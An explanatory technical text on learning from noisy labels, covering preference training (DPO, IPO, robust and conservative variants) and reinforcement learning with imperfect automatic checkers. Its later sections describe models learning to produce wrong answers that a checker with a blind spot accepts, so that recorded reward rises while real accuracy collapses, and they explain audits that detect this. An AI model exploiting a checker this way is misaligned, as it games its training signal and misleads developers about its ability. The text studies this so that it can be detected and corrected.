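The clean set was a twentieth the size of the noisy one, but training on it gave accuracy over 5 points higher than the best correction. For a similar task, buying clean labels would be the better choice even at nearly twenty times the price per label. The noisy pictures still helped, since training on both sets gave the best result, 80.4 percent. Patrini and colleagues did not try cross-entropy on the noisy labels followed by the clean ones, so it is unclear how much the correction contributed to that result.

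When labels are wrong at random with known error rates a and b, estimating a fraud probability near one half takes roughly 1/(1 − a − b)² times as many noisy labels as clean ones. That is about 2.8 noisy labels for each clean one when both rates are 0.2, and 25 when both are 0.4. If clean labels from experts cost five times as much as noisy labels from ordinary annotators, it is cheaper to buy noisy labels in the first case and expert labels in the second.

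Extra labels from the same annotators can't make up for the wrong labels on well-written frauds, because they would repeat the same mistake. To avoid relabeling everything, the operator could send experts only the messages to which her filter gives a middling fraud probability, such as 0.28. The experts would then review the 50 well-written frauds in each 1,000 messages, plus any harmless messages that look like them. This would correct the labels on 36 of the 38 frauds that the annotators had mislabeled.

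## Training on human preference labels that may be wrong

Suppose the mail operator also trains a language model to answer customers who ask about suspicious messages. Many replies could be good, so she can't record one correct answer as the label. Instead, she shows an annotator two replies to the same question and records which one the annotator prefers. The usual way to train on such comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Each label has two possible values, so learning to predict it is binary classification, and a wrong label is a flip from one class to the other.

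### From comparisons to cross-entropy

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives every reply a score r, called its reward. The probability that an annotator prefers reply A to reply B is

σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

This is the softmax function for two scores. Rewards of 1.2 and 0.4 give a probability of σ(0.8) = 0.69 that the annotator picks A. A reward model is a network that computes r from the question and the reply. If w is the reply the annotator chose and l is the one she rejected, developers train the reward model on

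−ln σ(r_w − r_l)

which is ordinary cross-entropy. In the example it is 0.37 if the annotator picks A and 1.17 if she picks B.

In the next stage, developers train the language model to earn a high reward without moving far from a reference model, usually a copy saved before this training. They maximise

average reward − β × (Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference model)

where β sets how strongly the reference model holds the new one back. Let π(y) be the probability that the new model gives reply y, and π_ref(y) the probability under the reference model. The best π multiplies each π_ref(y) by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

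r = β × ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + a constant

The constant is the same for every reply to a given question, so it cancels in r_w − r_l. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this to train the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, replaces the difference in rewards with a margin m:

m = β × [ln(π(w) / π_ref(w)) − ln(π(l) / π_ref(l))]

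DPO loss = −ln σ(m)

With β = 0.5, a model that has tripled the probability of the chosen reply and halved that of the rejected one has a margin of 0.5 × (ln 3 + ln 2) = 0.90 and a loss of 0.34. The loss depends only on the ratio of the two changes, so it stays the same if both probabilities then fall by a factor of a thousand.

### Pairs with a single label

If 80 percent of annotators prefer A and many of them label the pair, the average DPO loss is lowest when the margin m is about 1.39, where σ(m) = 0.8. If only one annotator labels the pair and picks A, the loss is −ln σ(m), which keeps falling as m grows, so no finite margin minimises it. Collecting three labels often doesn't fix this, because all three annotators would pick A 51 percent of the time.

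Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that when every label for a pair agrees, minimising the DPO loss drives the rejected reply's probability to zero, whatever the value of β. They suggest that training with a separate reward model is less prone to this, because developers regularise reward models and these rarely fit the labels completely. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) builds on a similar idea by training the language model to match a reward model's scores. It reports results similar to DPO's on unbiased preference data and much better on biased data.

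Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed a squared loss with a finite target, called identity preference optimisation or IPO. If h is the margin without the factor β, then

IPO loss = (h − 1/(2τ))²

where τ plays the role of β. Suppose the reference model gives two replies a probability of one half each, and annotators always prefer the first. IPO raises its probability to 0.62 for τ = 1, 0.73 for τ = 0.5 and 0.993 for τ = 0.1, while DPO raises it to 1 in every case. Random flips at a rate ε shrink IPO's average target by a factor of 1 − 2ε but leave its sign unchanged.

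A fixed target can also be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that a model can reach zero IPO loss and still favour the rejected reply. For example, if the reference model makes the rejected reply five times as probable as the chosen one, meeting a target of h = 1 multiplies the chosen reply's odds by only 2.7, so the rejected reply is still 1.8 times as probable.

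IPO has not consistently outperformed DPO on benchmarks. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges the replies. With a Llama 3 model, IPO's length-adjusted win rate was 38.3 percent and DPO's was 46.8 percent, but with a Mistral model IPO led by 24.0 to 22.5 percent.

### How often annotators disagree

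*RE-PO*, a 2026 conference paper on robust preference training, lists annotators' mistakes, inconsistent instructions, uneven expertise and low effort among the causes of wrong labels. Researchers seldom know the right label for a pair, so they usually measure how often people agree. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), who trained OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reported that their annotators agreed on about 73 percent of comparisons. Bai and colleagues (2022) found about 63 percent agreement between Anthropic researchers and the crowd workers who labelled the company's helpful-harmless data.

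Turning agreement into an error rate takes an assumption. If every pair has one right answer and each annotator independently gets a share ε wrong, two annotators agree with probability

(1 − ε)² + ε²

Agreement of 73 percent then implies an ε of about 0.16. But annotators would agree just as often if nobody made a mistake and their preferences split 84 to 16 on every pair.

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner subset of UltraFeedback, a large preference collection with scored replies, by removing pairs whose scores differed by 0.5 or less. This took out 31 percent of the 61,100 training pairs, which gives an idea of how many are close calls. Those labels aren't necessarily wrong, but an annotator could easily have chosen the other way. Xu and colleagues also cite a finding that a 10 percent increase in flipped labels can lower a model's win rate by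 30 percent.

### Two corrections that differ by a sign

Write L(m) for the DPO loss −ln σ(m). L(−m) is then the loss for the same pair with its label flipped. In 2023 Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed a mixture of the two, known as conservative DPO:

conservative loss = (1 − ε) × L(m) + ε × L(−m)

The slope of the loss is zero when σ(m) = 1 − ε, so the best margin for a single pair is ln((1 − ε)/ε), or about 2.2 for ε = 0.1. This is equivalent to label smoothing, and it keeps the best margin finite.

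Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the flipped loss instead:

robust loss = [(1 − ε) × L(m) − ε × L(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

This is the unbiased loss from the mail filter, applied to preference pairs. Because L(−m) equals L(m) + m, the two corrections differ from the DPO loss only by a multiple of the margin:

conservative loss = L(m) + ε × m

robust loss = L(m) − m × ε/(1 − 2ε)

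The table gives all three losses for one pair with ε = 0.1.

| Margin m | DPO | Conservative | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.127 | 1.927 | 2.377 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 2.2 | 0.105 | 0.325 | −0.170 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.507 | −0.618 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 1.000 | −1.250 |

Like the mail filter's unbiased loss, the robust loss has no lower bound. Each extra unit of margin lowers it by at least 0.125, even when the label is wrong. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this problem in their theory by assuming limits on the model's parameters and scores. In practice, a developer has to rely on short training or some other restraint.

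With unlimited labels, the robust loss is more accurate than the conservative loss. Suppose 80 percent of people prefer A and 10 percent of labels flip at random, so that 74 percent of labels favour A. A model trained to minimise the DPO loss predicts 74 percent, while the robust loss recovers the original 80 percent. The conservative loss gives 69 percent because it adds the noise a second time. It is therefore better understood as a way to limit overconfidence than as a correction for flipped labels.

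Some papers confuse the names. Sun and colleagues print the formula with the plus sign, call it rDPO (the usual abbreviation for robust DPO) and credit it to Chowdhury and colleagues. Their results table has a separate method called R-DPO. In the machine-learning library PyTorch, the label-smoothing setting of the DPO loss computes the conservative version. Readers comparing published results can tell the versions apart by the sign in the formula or the code.

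Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses on film reviews. A small language model, GPT-2 large, continued reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. The researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference in reward, then flipped 40 percent of the labels at random. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 with the robust loss, the same as for DPO on clean labels. It was 0.88 with ordinary DPO, 0.83 with the conservative loss and 0.82 with IPO. These are ideal conditions for the robust loss, since the flips are random and the developer knows their rate.

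The robust loss can also help when nobody has added any flips. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CompassDPO*, trained four models on about 27,000 safety comparisons and had GPT-4.1 mini judge the replies. These are the win rates:

| Model | DPO | IPO | Conservative | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 44.2% | 45.3% | 45.3% | 46.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.7% | 72.7% | 72.9% | 81.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 69.2% | 70.2% | 59.5% | 82.1% |
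| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.8% | 74.0% | 67.7% | 82.7% |

The original labels may contain errors that the robust loss corrects. But the robust loss also pushes every margin harder than DPO does, and the conservative loss pushes less hard. The conservative loss did worse than DPO on three of the four models, so the strength of the push could explain much of the pattern even if no labels were wrong.

### Flip rates that depend on the pair

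Annotators probably make more mistakes on long or similar replies than on short and obviously different ones. Xu and colleagues therefore give each pair x its own flip rate ε_x:

loss = −ln[(1 − ε_x) × σ(m) + ε_x × σ(−m)]

This is forward correction with a separate rate for each pair. A pair with ε_x = 0.5 has no influence, and above 0.5 training favours the reply the annotator rejected. Xu and colleagues predict ε_x by logistic regression from the lengths of the replies, their probabilities under the model and their implied rewards. They alternate between updating this predictor and the language model.

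They tested the method on UltraFeedback with Pythia-1B, a small language model. The table gives the share of unflipped test pairs in which the trained model's implied reward was higher for the preferred reply.

| Training labels flipped | DPO | Conservative | Robust | Separate rate for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 62.6% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
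| 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 56.7% | 56.9% | 71.0% |

With 30 percent of the labels flipped, the new loss led by 14 points. The quality of the replies differed much less. When another language model compared each trained model's replies with those of the model before preference training, the win rates were 69.8 percent for the new loss, 66.6 percent for the conservative loss and 64.7 percent for DPO.

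The artificial noise strongly favours the new method. Xu and colleagues flipped a label whenever a logistic model of the pair's features gave a value above 0.8, and their method fits a logistic model to similar features. They restricted the method to length features so that it couldn't match the noise exactly. Human mistakes may not follow such a rule. The small differences are also uncertain, because the repeated runs drew new test samples without retraining the models. The new loss even scored higher with 30 percent of labels flipped than with 10 percent.

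The experiment shows how badly assuming a single flip rate can fail when mistakes follow a pattern. With 40 percent of labels flipped in a pattern, the robust loss scored 47.7 percent, slightly worse than chance, although it had coped with 40 percent random flips on the film reviews. Deliberate flips can do further damage because an attacker can choose which labels to flip to steer the model towards a particular target, as *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) explains.

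### When disagreement is not noise

As with the mail labels, a 70 to 30 split among annotators could come from wrong labels or from real differences in preference. The corrections above assume that the labels are wrong. If 80 percent of people prefer A and all the labels are correct, but the operator sets the flip rate in the robust loss to 0.2, the corrected share for A is (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 1, and the model learns that everybody prefers A.

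Preference labels also don't record how strongly people prefer one option. Suppose 60 percent of customers prefer A by 1 unit of benefit and 40 percent prefer B by 5 units. A gets 60 percent of the labels, so a Bradley-Terry model gives A a reward ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher than B's. But choosing B instead of A would raise the average benefit by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 units.

Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is not among the model's inputs, such as who the annotator is or whether her instructions stressed helpfulness or safety. They proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on such data ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of votes against the alternatives.

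The reason is visible in the gradient. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the slope for a reply's reward is zero when

sum of the shares that prefer it to each alternative = sum of σ(its reward − the alternative's reward)

A reply with a higher reward has a larger right-hand side, so it must also have a larger total share.

Borda count can rank a reply above one that most customers prefer. Suppose 60 percent of customers rank three replies A, B, C and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A. A gets 60 percent of the votes against each alternative. B gets 40 percent against A and 100 percent against C, which averages 70 percent. The reward model therefore ranks B first and predicts that only 42 percent of customers prefer A to B, when 60 percent do. Removing C from the data would put A back in first place, so the ranking depends on which other replies the operator included. Switching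 to IPO doesn't avoid this, because Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed it to maximise the same average share of votes, minus a penalty for diverging from the reference model.

The two-reply example assumes that customers always choose the reply they prefer. If each customer instead chose at random according to her own Bradley-Terry probabilities, those who weakly preferred A would pick it 73 percent of the time, and those who strongly preferred B would pick A 0.7 percent of the time. A's total share would be 0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.007, or 44 percent, so the labels would favour B. Inconsistent choices can therefore reveal how strong a preference is, and a correction that treats them all as errors could discard that information.

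Average benefit may also be the wrong goal. Unlike majority voting, it requires a common unit for different people's benefits, and customers can gain influence by exaggerating theirs. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) instead looks for Pareto-optimal solutions, where no group can do better without another doing worse. In the two-reply example, both A and B are Pareto-optimal, so someone still has to choose between them.

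Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a distribution of scores for each reply instead of a single score. A wide spread suggests hidden context, and a developer can avoid replies that score very badly for some people. They do not establish when the estimated distribution will be accurate. In the two-reply example, a developer could not tell from the 60-to-40 split alone that one group cares five times as much. If the operator knows which group a customer belongs to, a simpler remedy is to make the group an input, so the model can give A to one group and B to the other.

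She can also measure how much of the disagreement is error by showing annotators some of the same pairs again a few weeks later. An annotator who gets 10 percent of labels wrong at random would contradict herself on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 percent of the repeated pairs. If annotators contradict themselves that often but disagree with one another on 27 percent of pairs, the flip rate to enter is about 0.10, not the 0.16 implied by their disagreement, which would count some real differences of opinion as mistakes.

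## Rewarding correct answers when the checker makes mistakes

A program can check some answers without a human judge. For example, if the mail operator's language model has to add up what a customer lost to a fraud, a short program can compare its total with the correct one. Developers train models on mathematics and programming this way, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes an answer, an automatic checker gives it a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. The checker's rewards replace an annotator's labels, so a wrong reward is a form of label noise.

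### Average reward as zero-one loss

Let p be the probability that the model answers a question correctly. If the checker makes no mistakes, the average reward is p and the expected zero-one loss is 1 − p, so maximising the reward minimises the loss. "I don't know" and a wrong answer both earn 0, so this reward also favours guessing.

The reward jumps between 0 and 1 and has no useful slope, but its average does:

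average reward = sum over answers y of π(y) × r(y)

Here π(y) is the probability that the model writes answer y, and r(y) is the reward. The gradient of π(y) is π(y) times the gradient of ln π(y), so

gradient of average reward = average of r(y) × gradient of ln π(y)

A language model has too many possible answers to list, but a developer can estimate this average by sampling N answers, summing the gradients of ln π(y) for the accepted ones and dividing by N. The estimate uses only gradients of the model's log-probabilities, so the checker can be any program.

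In the mail filter example, sampling gives the right slopes on average. With probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and "fraud" as the correct answer, the filter samples "fraud" 20 percent of the time, so the average estimate is 0.2 times the gradient of ln p_y. This gives the earlier slopes for the expected zero-one loss, with the signs reversed because training now maximises reward.

The method therefore has the same weakness on hard questions. If p is 0.01, a group of 16 samples contains no correct answer 85 percent of the time, and the model then learns nothing from the question.

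Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average reward for the group of answers to the same question, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer counts as +1.73 and each wrong one as −0.58.

### Recovering the logarithm

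Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, propose maximising ln p instead of p, which amounts to using cross-entropy with "a correct answer" as the recorded label. The logarithm has the expansion

ln p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − ...

The term (1 − p)^k is the probability that k independent attempts all fail. Ordinary training keeps only the first term, −(1 − p), which is the average reward minus 1. Raising p from 1 to 2 percent therefore counts as much as raising it from 50 to 51 percent. Under the logarithm, the first improvement counts 35 times as much as the second.

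The change to the estimator takes one line of code. Ordinary training divides the summed gradients of the correct answers by N, the number of samples. The new method, MaxRL, divides by K, the number of correct samples, and skips the question if K is zero. If one of 16 sampled answers is correct, its gradient gets a weight of 1 instead of 1/16.

Dividing by K works because the gradient of ln p equals the average gradient of ln π(y) over correct answers. The estimator averages over the correct answers it finds, and it finds at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Its expected value is therefore

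(1 − (1 − p)^N) × gradient of ln p = ((1 − (1 − p)^N) / p) × gradient of p

This is the gradient of the first N terms of the expansion, so more samples bring the objective closer to the logarithm. In ordinary training, more samples only make the estimate less noisy. The table shows the factor by which each method multiplies the gradient of p.

| Success rate p | Average reward | GRPO | MaxRL, 16 terms | MaxRL, 128 terms | Log-likelihood |
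|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 72.4 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10.1 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

GRPO also gives extra weight to hard questions, but it gives just as much to questions the model almost always gets right.

In their main test on language models, Tajwar and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems for 1,000 steps, sampling 16 answers per problem. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO at answering correctly on the first attempt. The difference was larger for the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. In seven of eight comparisons, this chance was higher with MaxRL than with either GRPO or the original model, while GRPO often reduced it. A user with a perfect checker to pick out correct answers would need 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples with MaxRL.

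A test on ImageNet photographs compared MaxRL directly with cross-entropy. An image classifier rewarded only for correct classes made almost no progress under ordinary reinforcement learning, even with many samples per picture. With enough samples, MaxRL came close to cross-entropy. The 1/p weight matters a great deal with 1,000 classes because an untrained network is rarely right.

An operator who only counts correct answers still cares about the average reward, so for her the logarithm is a surrogate, as cross-entropy was for the error rate. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to graded rewards by maximising the average logarithm of the chance of exceeding each possible reward level.

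### Checker errors and the number J

Real checkers make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a wrong answer that the checker accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.3, the checker accepts 70 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones. The average recorded reward is then

0.7 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.6 × p

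In general, it is the false-positive rate plus J × p, where

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

J, which statisticians call Youden's index, is the factor 1 − a − b from the unbiased correction for mail labels. As long as J is positive and the same for every question, the model with the highest recorded reward also has the highest accuracy.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, compiles measured error rates. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of about 0.90. A language model used as the checker rejected 16.2 percent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones, for a J of 0.50. Unit tests tend to err by accepting wrong programs, because they cover only some of the possible inputs.

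### Do hard questions magnify the errors?

MaxRL gives more weight to hard questions, where most accepted answers are false positives. With the error rates above and p = 0.01, the checker accepts 10.6 percent of answers, and 93 percent of those are wrong.

If the errors are random, they mostly weaken the method. The full log-likelihood weight depends on the recorded acceptance rate, so at p = 0.01 the gradient of p is multiplied by 0.6/0.106 = 5.7 instead of 100. At p = 0.5 the factor is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 instead of 2. Training still moves in the right direction, but it loses most of the extra emphasis on hard questions.

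The danger is greater if the checker has a blind spot, a kind of wrong answer that it always accepts. Suppose that on one hard question the model gives the right answer once in 1,000 attempts and a blind-spot answer once in 100. The checker then accepts 1.1 percent of answers, and ten out of eleven of those are wrong. The log-likelihood weight for this question is 91, compared with 2 for a question with a success rate of one half. Ordinary training would weight the two equally, so MaxRL increases the hard question's relative weight by a factor of about 45. With only 16 terms, the factor is about seven.

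This calculation suggests that MaxRL needs a more reliable checker than ordinary training does, but experiments haven't settled this yet. Tajwar and colleagues treat the checker's verdicts as correct in their main experiments, and Gupta and Joshi's review doesn't cover MaxRL.

### Learning, standstill and collapse

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether random checker errors only slow learning or also change where it ends. They modelled GRPO as a competition between right and wrong answers to one question. In their model the success rate changes at a speed of

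η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the recorded rewards. All the factors except J are positive while p is between 0 and 1, so the sign of J determines the direction:

- If J is above zero, p rises towards 1.
- If J is zero, the checker accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and p stays where it is on average.
- If J is below zero, the checker accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, and p falls towards 0.

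With the error rates of 0.1 and 0.3, J/σ is 61 percent of its error-free value at p = 0.5 but only 19 percent at p = 0.01. Random errors therefore slow learning most on the hardest questions, and they also slow the last stage of training. The share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² with a perfect checker, where t is training time, but in proportion to 1/t if there are any false negatives. Reducing the share to a hundredth then takes 100 times as much training time instead of 10 times.

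Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on Python programming with a 3-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But the runs lasted only two passes through the data, and errors still lowered the final score. Gupta and Joshi report a score of 20.8 with clean rewards. At J = 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, so two checkers with the same J need not be equally good.

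The prediction of equal final accuracy also assumes that nothing holds the model near its starting point. Many developers add the Kullback-Leibler penalty used in preference training, which does hold it there. The best model under this penalty multiplies the reference model's odds of a right answer by exp(J/β). If the reference model is right 20 percent of the time and β is 0.2, a perfect checker gives a success rate of 97 percent. With J = 0.6, the rate is only 83 percent, however long training lasts. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, likewise found that noise weakens the learning signal and makes training end at a worse point.

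### Correcting the reward

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, adapted the backward and forward corrections for noisy labels. Their backward correction replaces the recorded reward with

(recorded reward − false-positive rate) / J

If a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.5 and a rejected one gets −0.167. Right answers then average 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.167 = 1, and wrong ones average 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.167 = 0, as they would with a perfect checker.

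The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, here 0.3. It multiplies the gradient of an accepted answer by 0.3 and that of a rejected answer by −0.7. The checker accepts 70% of right answers, so their average weight is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. It accepts 10% of wrong answers, so their average weight is 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.6. Pushing the model away from wrong answers with a weight of −0.6 has the same average effect as pushing it towards right ones with a weight of 0.6.

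Both formulas only stretch and shift the original reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation, which would undo the correction completely, so Cai and colleagues apply it without that step. In theory, shifting all rewards by a constant doesn't change the average gradient, so the correction only changes the size of the steps and the weight of the reward relative to the Kullback-Leibler penalty. In the example above, dividing the reward by 0.6 would restore the success rate of 97 percent, but so would lowering β from 0.2 to 0.12.

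Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by using a small language model to recheck a random sample of rejected answers. If the rule-based checker accepts 40 answers and rejects 60, and the language model overturns one of six sampled rejections, then an estimated 10 of the 60 rejected answers are correct. That makes 50 correct answers in total and a false-negative rate of 10/50, or 0.2. They smooth this figure over many steps because each sample is small. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

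| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language model as checker | Rules with second opinions | Second opinions and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

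Training with the forward correction scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than training with the rule-based checker alone. Using a language model as the only checker was worse in every case and left the Llama model below its starting point. Random errors with a J near 0.5 would slow learning but not reverse it, so the language model checker's mistakes on the Llama model's answers probably followed a pattern.

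A test with artificial errors gave a far larger gain. Cai and colleagues set the false-positive rate to 0.2 and the false-negative rate to 0.05 or 0.45, depending on how the model presented its answer. Accuracy for the smallest Qwen model fell from 20.3 to 17.6 percent without correction and rose to 31.9 percent with the forward correction. Some of this gain may come from dropping GRPO's usual scaling rather than from knowing the error rates. In a separate test with a true false-negative rate of 0.2, accuracy hardly changed when the researchers entered somewhat higher or lower values. Training on the same faulty rewards, with the new scaling but an assumed error rate of zero, would help separate the effect of the scaling from that of knowing the error rates.

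### Errors the model can learn to repeat

Random errors don't depend on anything about the model's answer except whether it is right. The model cannot learn to cause them, so their rates stay constant during training. Systematic errors depend on some other feature of the answer, and training can make that feature more or less common.

The hard question with a blind spot shows how this makes a measurement of J taken before training unreliable. At the start, the checker accepts every right answer and about 1 percent of wrong ones, so J is about 0.99. Training with a Kullback-Leibler penalty multiplies the probabilities of right answers and blind-spot answers by the same factor, because both earn a reward of 1. If the penalty is weak enough for all other answers to disappear, 91 percent of the model's answers are then wrong. The checker accepts all of them, so J falls to zero.

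The backward and forward corrections don't help, because they also treat all accepted answers alike. Cai and colleagues show that the remaining bias depends on how closely the checker's verdict is related to the gradient among equally correct answers. They recommend combining the correction with a better checker in such cases.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested both types of error on long sums with decimals, where they could compare the results with those from an exact checker. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps, and chose the difficulty so that accuracy would rise from about 20 to 90 percent with clean rewards. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. Systematic false negatives had the same result, even when the checker at first rejected almost every right answer. The models learned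 to avoid the feature that caused the rejections and then improved normally.

Systematic false positives did more harm. In some runs, accuracy stopped rising well below its normal level because the checker soon accepted almost every answer, right or wrong. In others, accuracy collapsed. Gupta and Joshi report that one such error left accuracy at 64.3 percent and another reduced it to 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent for clean training.

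Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how common the feature is at the start and how it relates to real success. To measure the second, they score the sampled answers with the exact checker and compare answers that have the feature with the average for the same question. If a common feature goes with better answers, rewarding it limits progress but doesn't destroy the skill. If it goes with worse answers, accuracy collapses. Rare features that go with worse answers tend to fade because the correct rewards discourage them.

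The initial error rate doesn't predict these outcomes. In one comparison, a checker that wrongly accepted a strictly smaller set of answers did more damage than one that accepted a larger set, because its errors all pushed the model in the same direction. When the exact checker was used at every tenth step, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the rewarded feature and combined it with correct work.

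The researchers designed the checker errors in these experiments, and a real blind spot doesn't always have the same effect. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined wrong programs that incomplete unit tests accepted. Gupta and Joshi report that the faulty tests raised the recorded training reward by 8.37 points but changed held-out accuracy by only 0.20, and that the false positives did not become more common over 800 steps. Training can reinforce a blind-spot answer only if the model produces it often enough.

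### Is noise harmless or destructive?

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) randomly flipped unit test results while training models to write programs. Gupta and Joshi report that the best validation reward stayed within 2 points of clean training when up to 15 percent of results were flipped for whole groups of answers. Flipping 10 percent of results for individual answers lowered the reward by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Plesner and colleagues say that their controlled experiments do not model persistent blind spots.

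Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reached the opposite conclusion with a different kind of error. They replaced correct reference answers with wrong, model-generated ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10 percent of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. The forward correction failed even with the true error rates.

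Calculating J for each question explains much of the disagreement. If the reference answer is wrong, the checker rejects every right answer, so the false-negative rate is 1 and J is minus the false-positive rate. Suppose the model is right half the time and gives the recorded wrong answer 10 percent of the time. The false-positive rate is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so J is −0.2 and training makes the model worse at that question. If one question in ten is like this and the rest have perfect references, the average J is still 0.88, which hides the problem. Random flips can also reward wrong answers, but the rewards are spread over many unrelated ones. A wrong reference repeatedly rewards one mistake that the model already tends to make, much as annotators who mislabel well-written frauds train a filter to do the same.

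Even purely random errors can substantially reduce performance in some set-ups. Gupta and Joshi put the drop in performance in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments at 0.2 to 30.7 points. Those runs had a fixed length, used a Kullback-Leibler penalty and omitted the usual limit on the size of each update. Restoring that limit in a short test recovered about 6 points.

Some of the evidence for robustness may also reflect what the models had learned in earlier training. In one experiment in the review, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards have a J of zero, so they should teach the model nothing. The gains did not carry over to Llama and OLMo2 models and largely vanished on a newer test. The Qwen model could reconstruct more than half of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60 percent of their text,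 which suggests that its earlier training data included them. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so a developer working with another family should run her own test.

### Auditing the checker

The operator can estimate both error rates by asking experts to judge samples of accepted and rejected answers. Suppose the checker accepts 400 of 1,000 answers, and experts find that 40 of 100 sampled acceptances are wrong and 5 of 100 sampled rejections are right. This implies 160 false positives and 30 false negatives, so 270 of the 1,000 answers are right and 730 are wrong. The false-negative rate is then 30/270 = 0.11, the false-positive rate is 160/730 = 0.22, and J is 0.67.

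She should repeat the audit on the model's new answers during training, as Gupta and Joshi recommend. If the recorded reward keeps rising while the accuracy measured by the experts stalls or falls, the model has probably learned to produce answers that the checker wrongly accepts. Reading the newly accepted wrong answers can show what they have in common. The operator can then repair the checker before resuming from a model saved before the false-positive rate rose.
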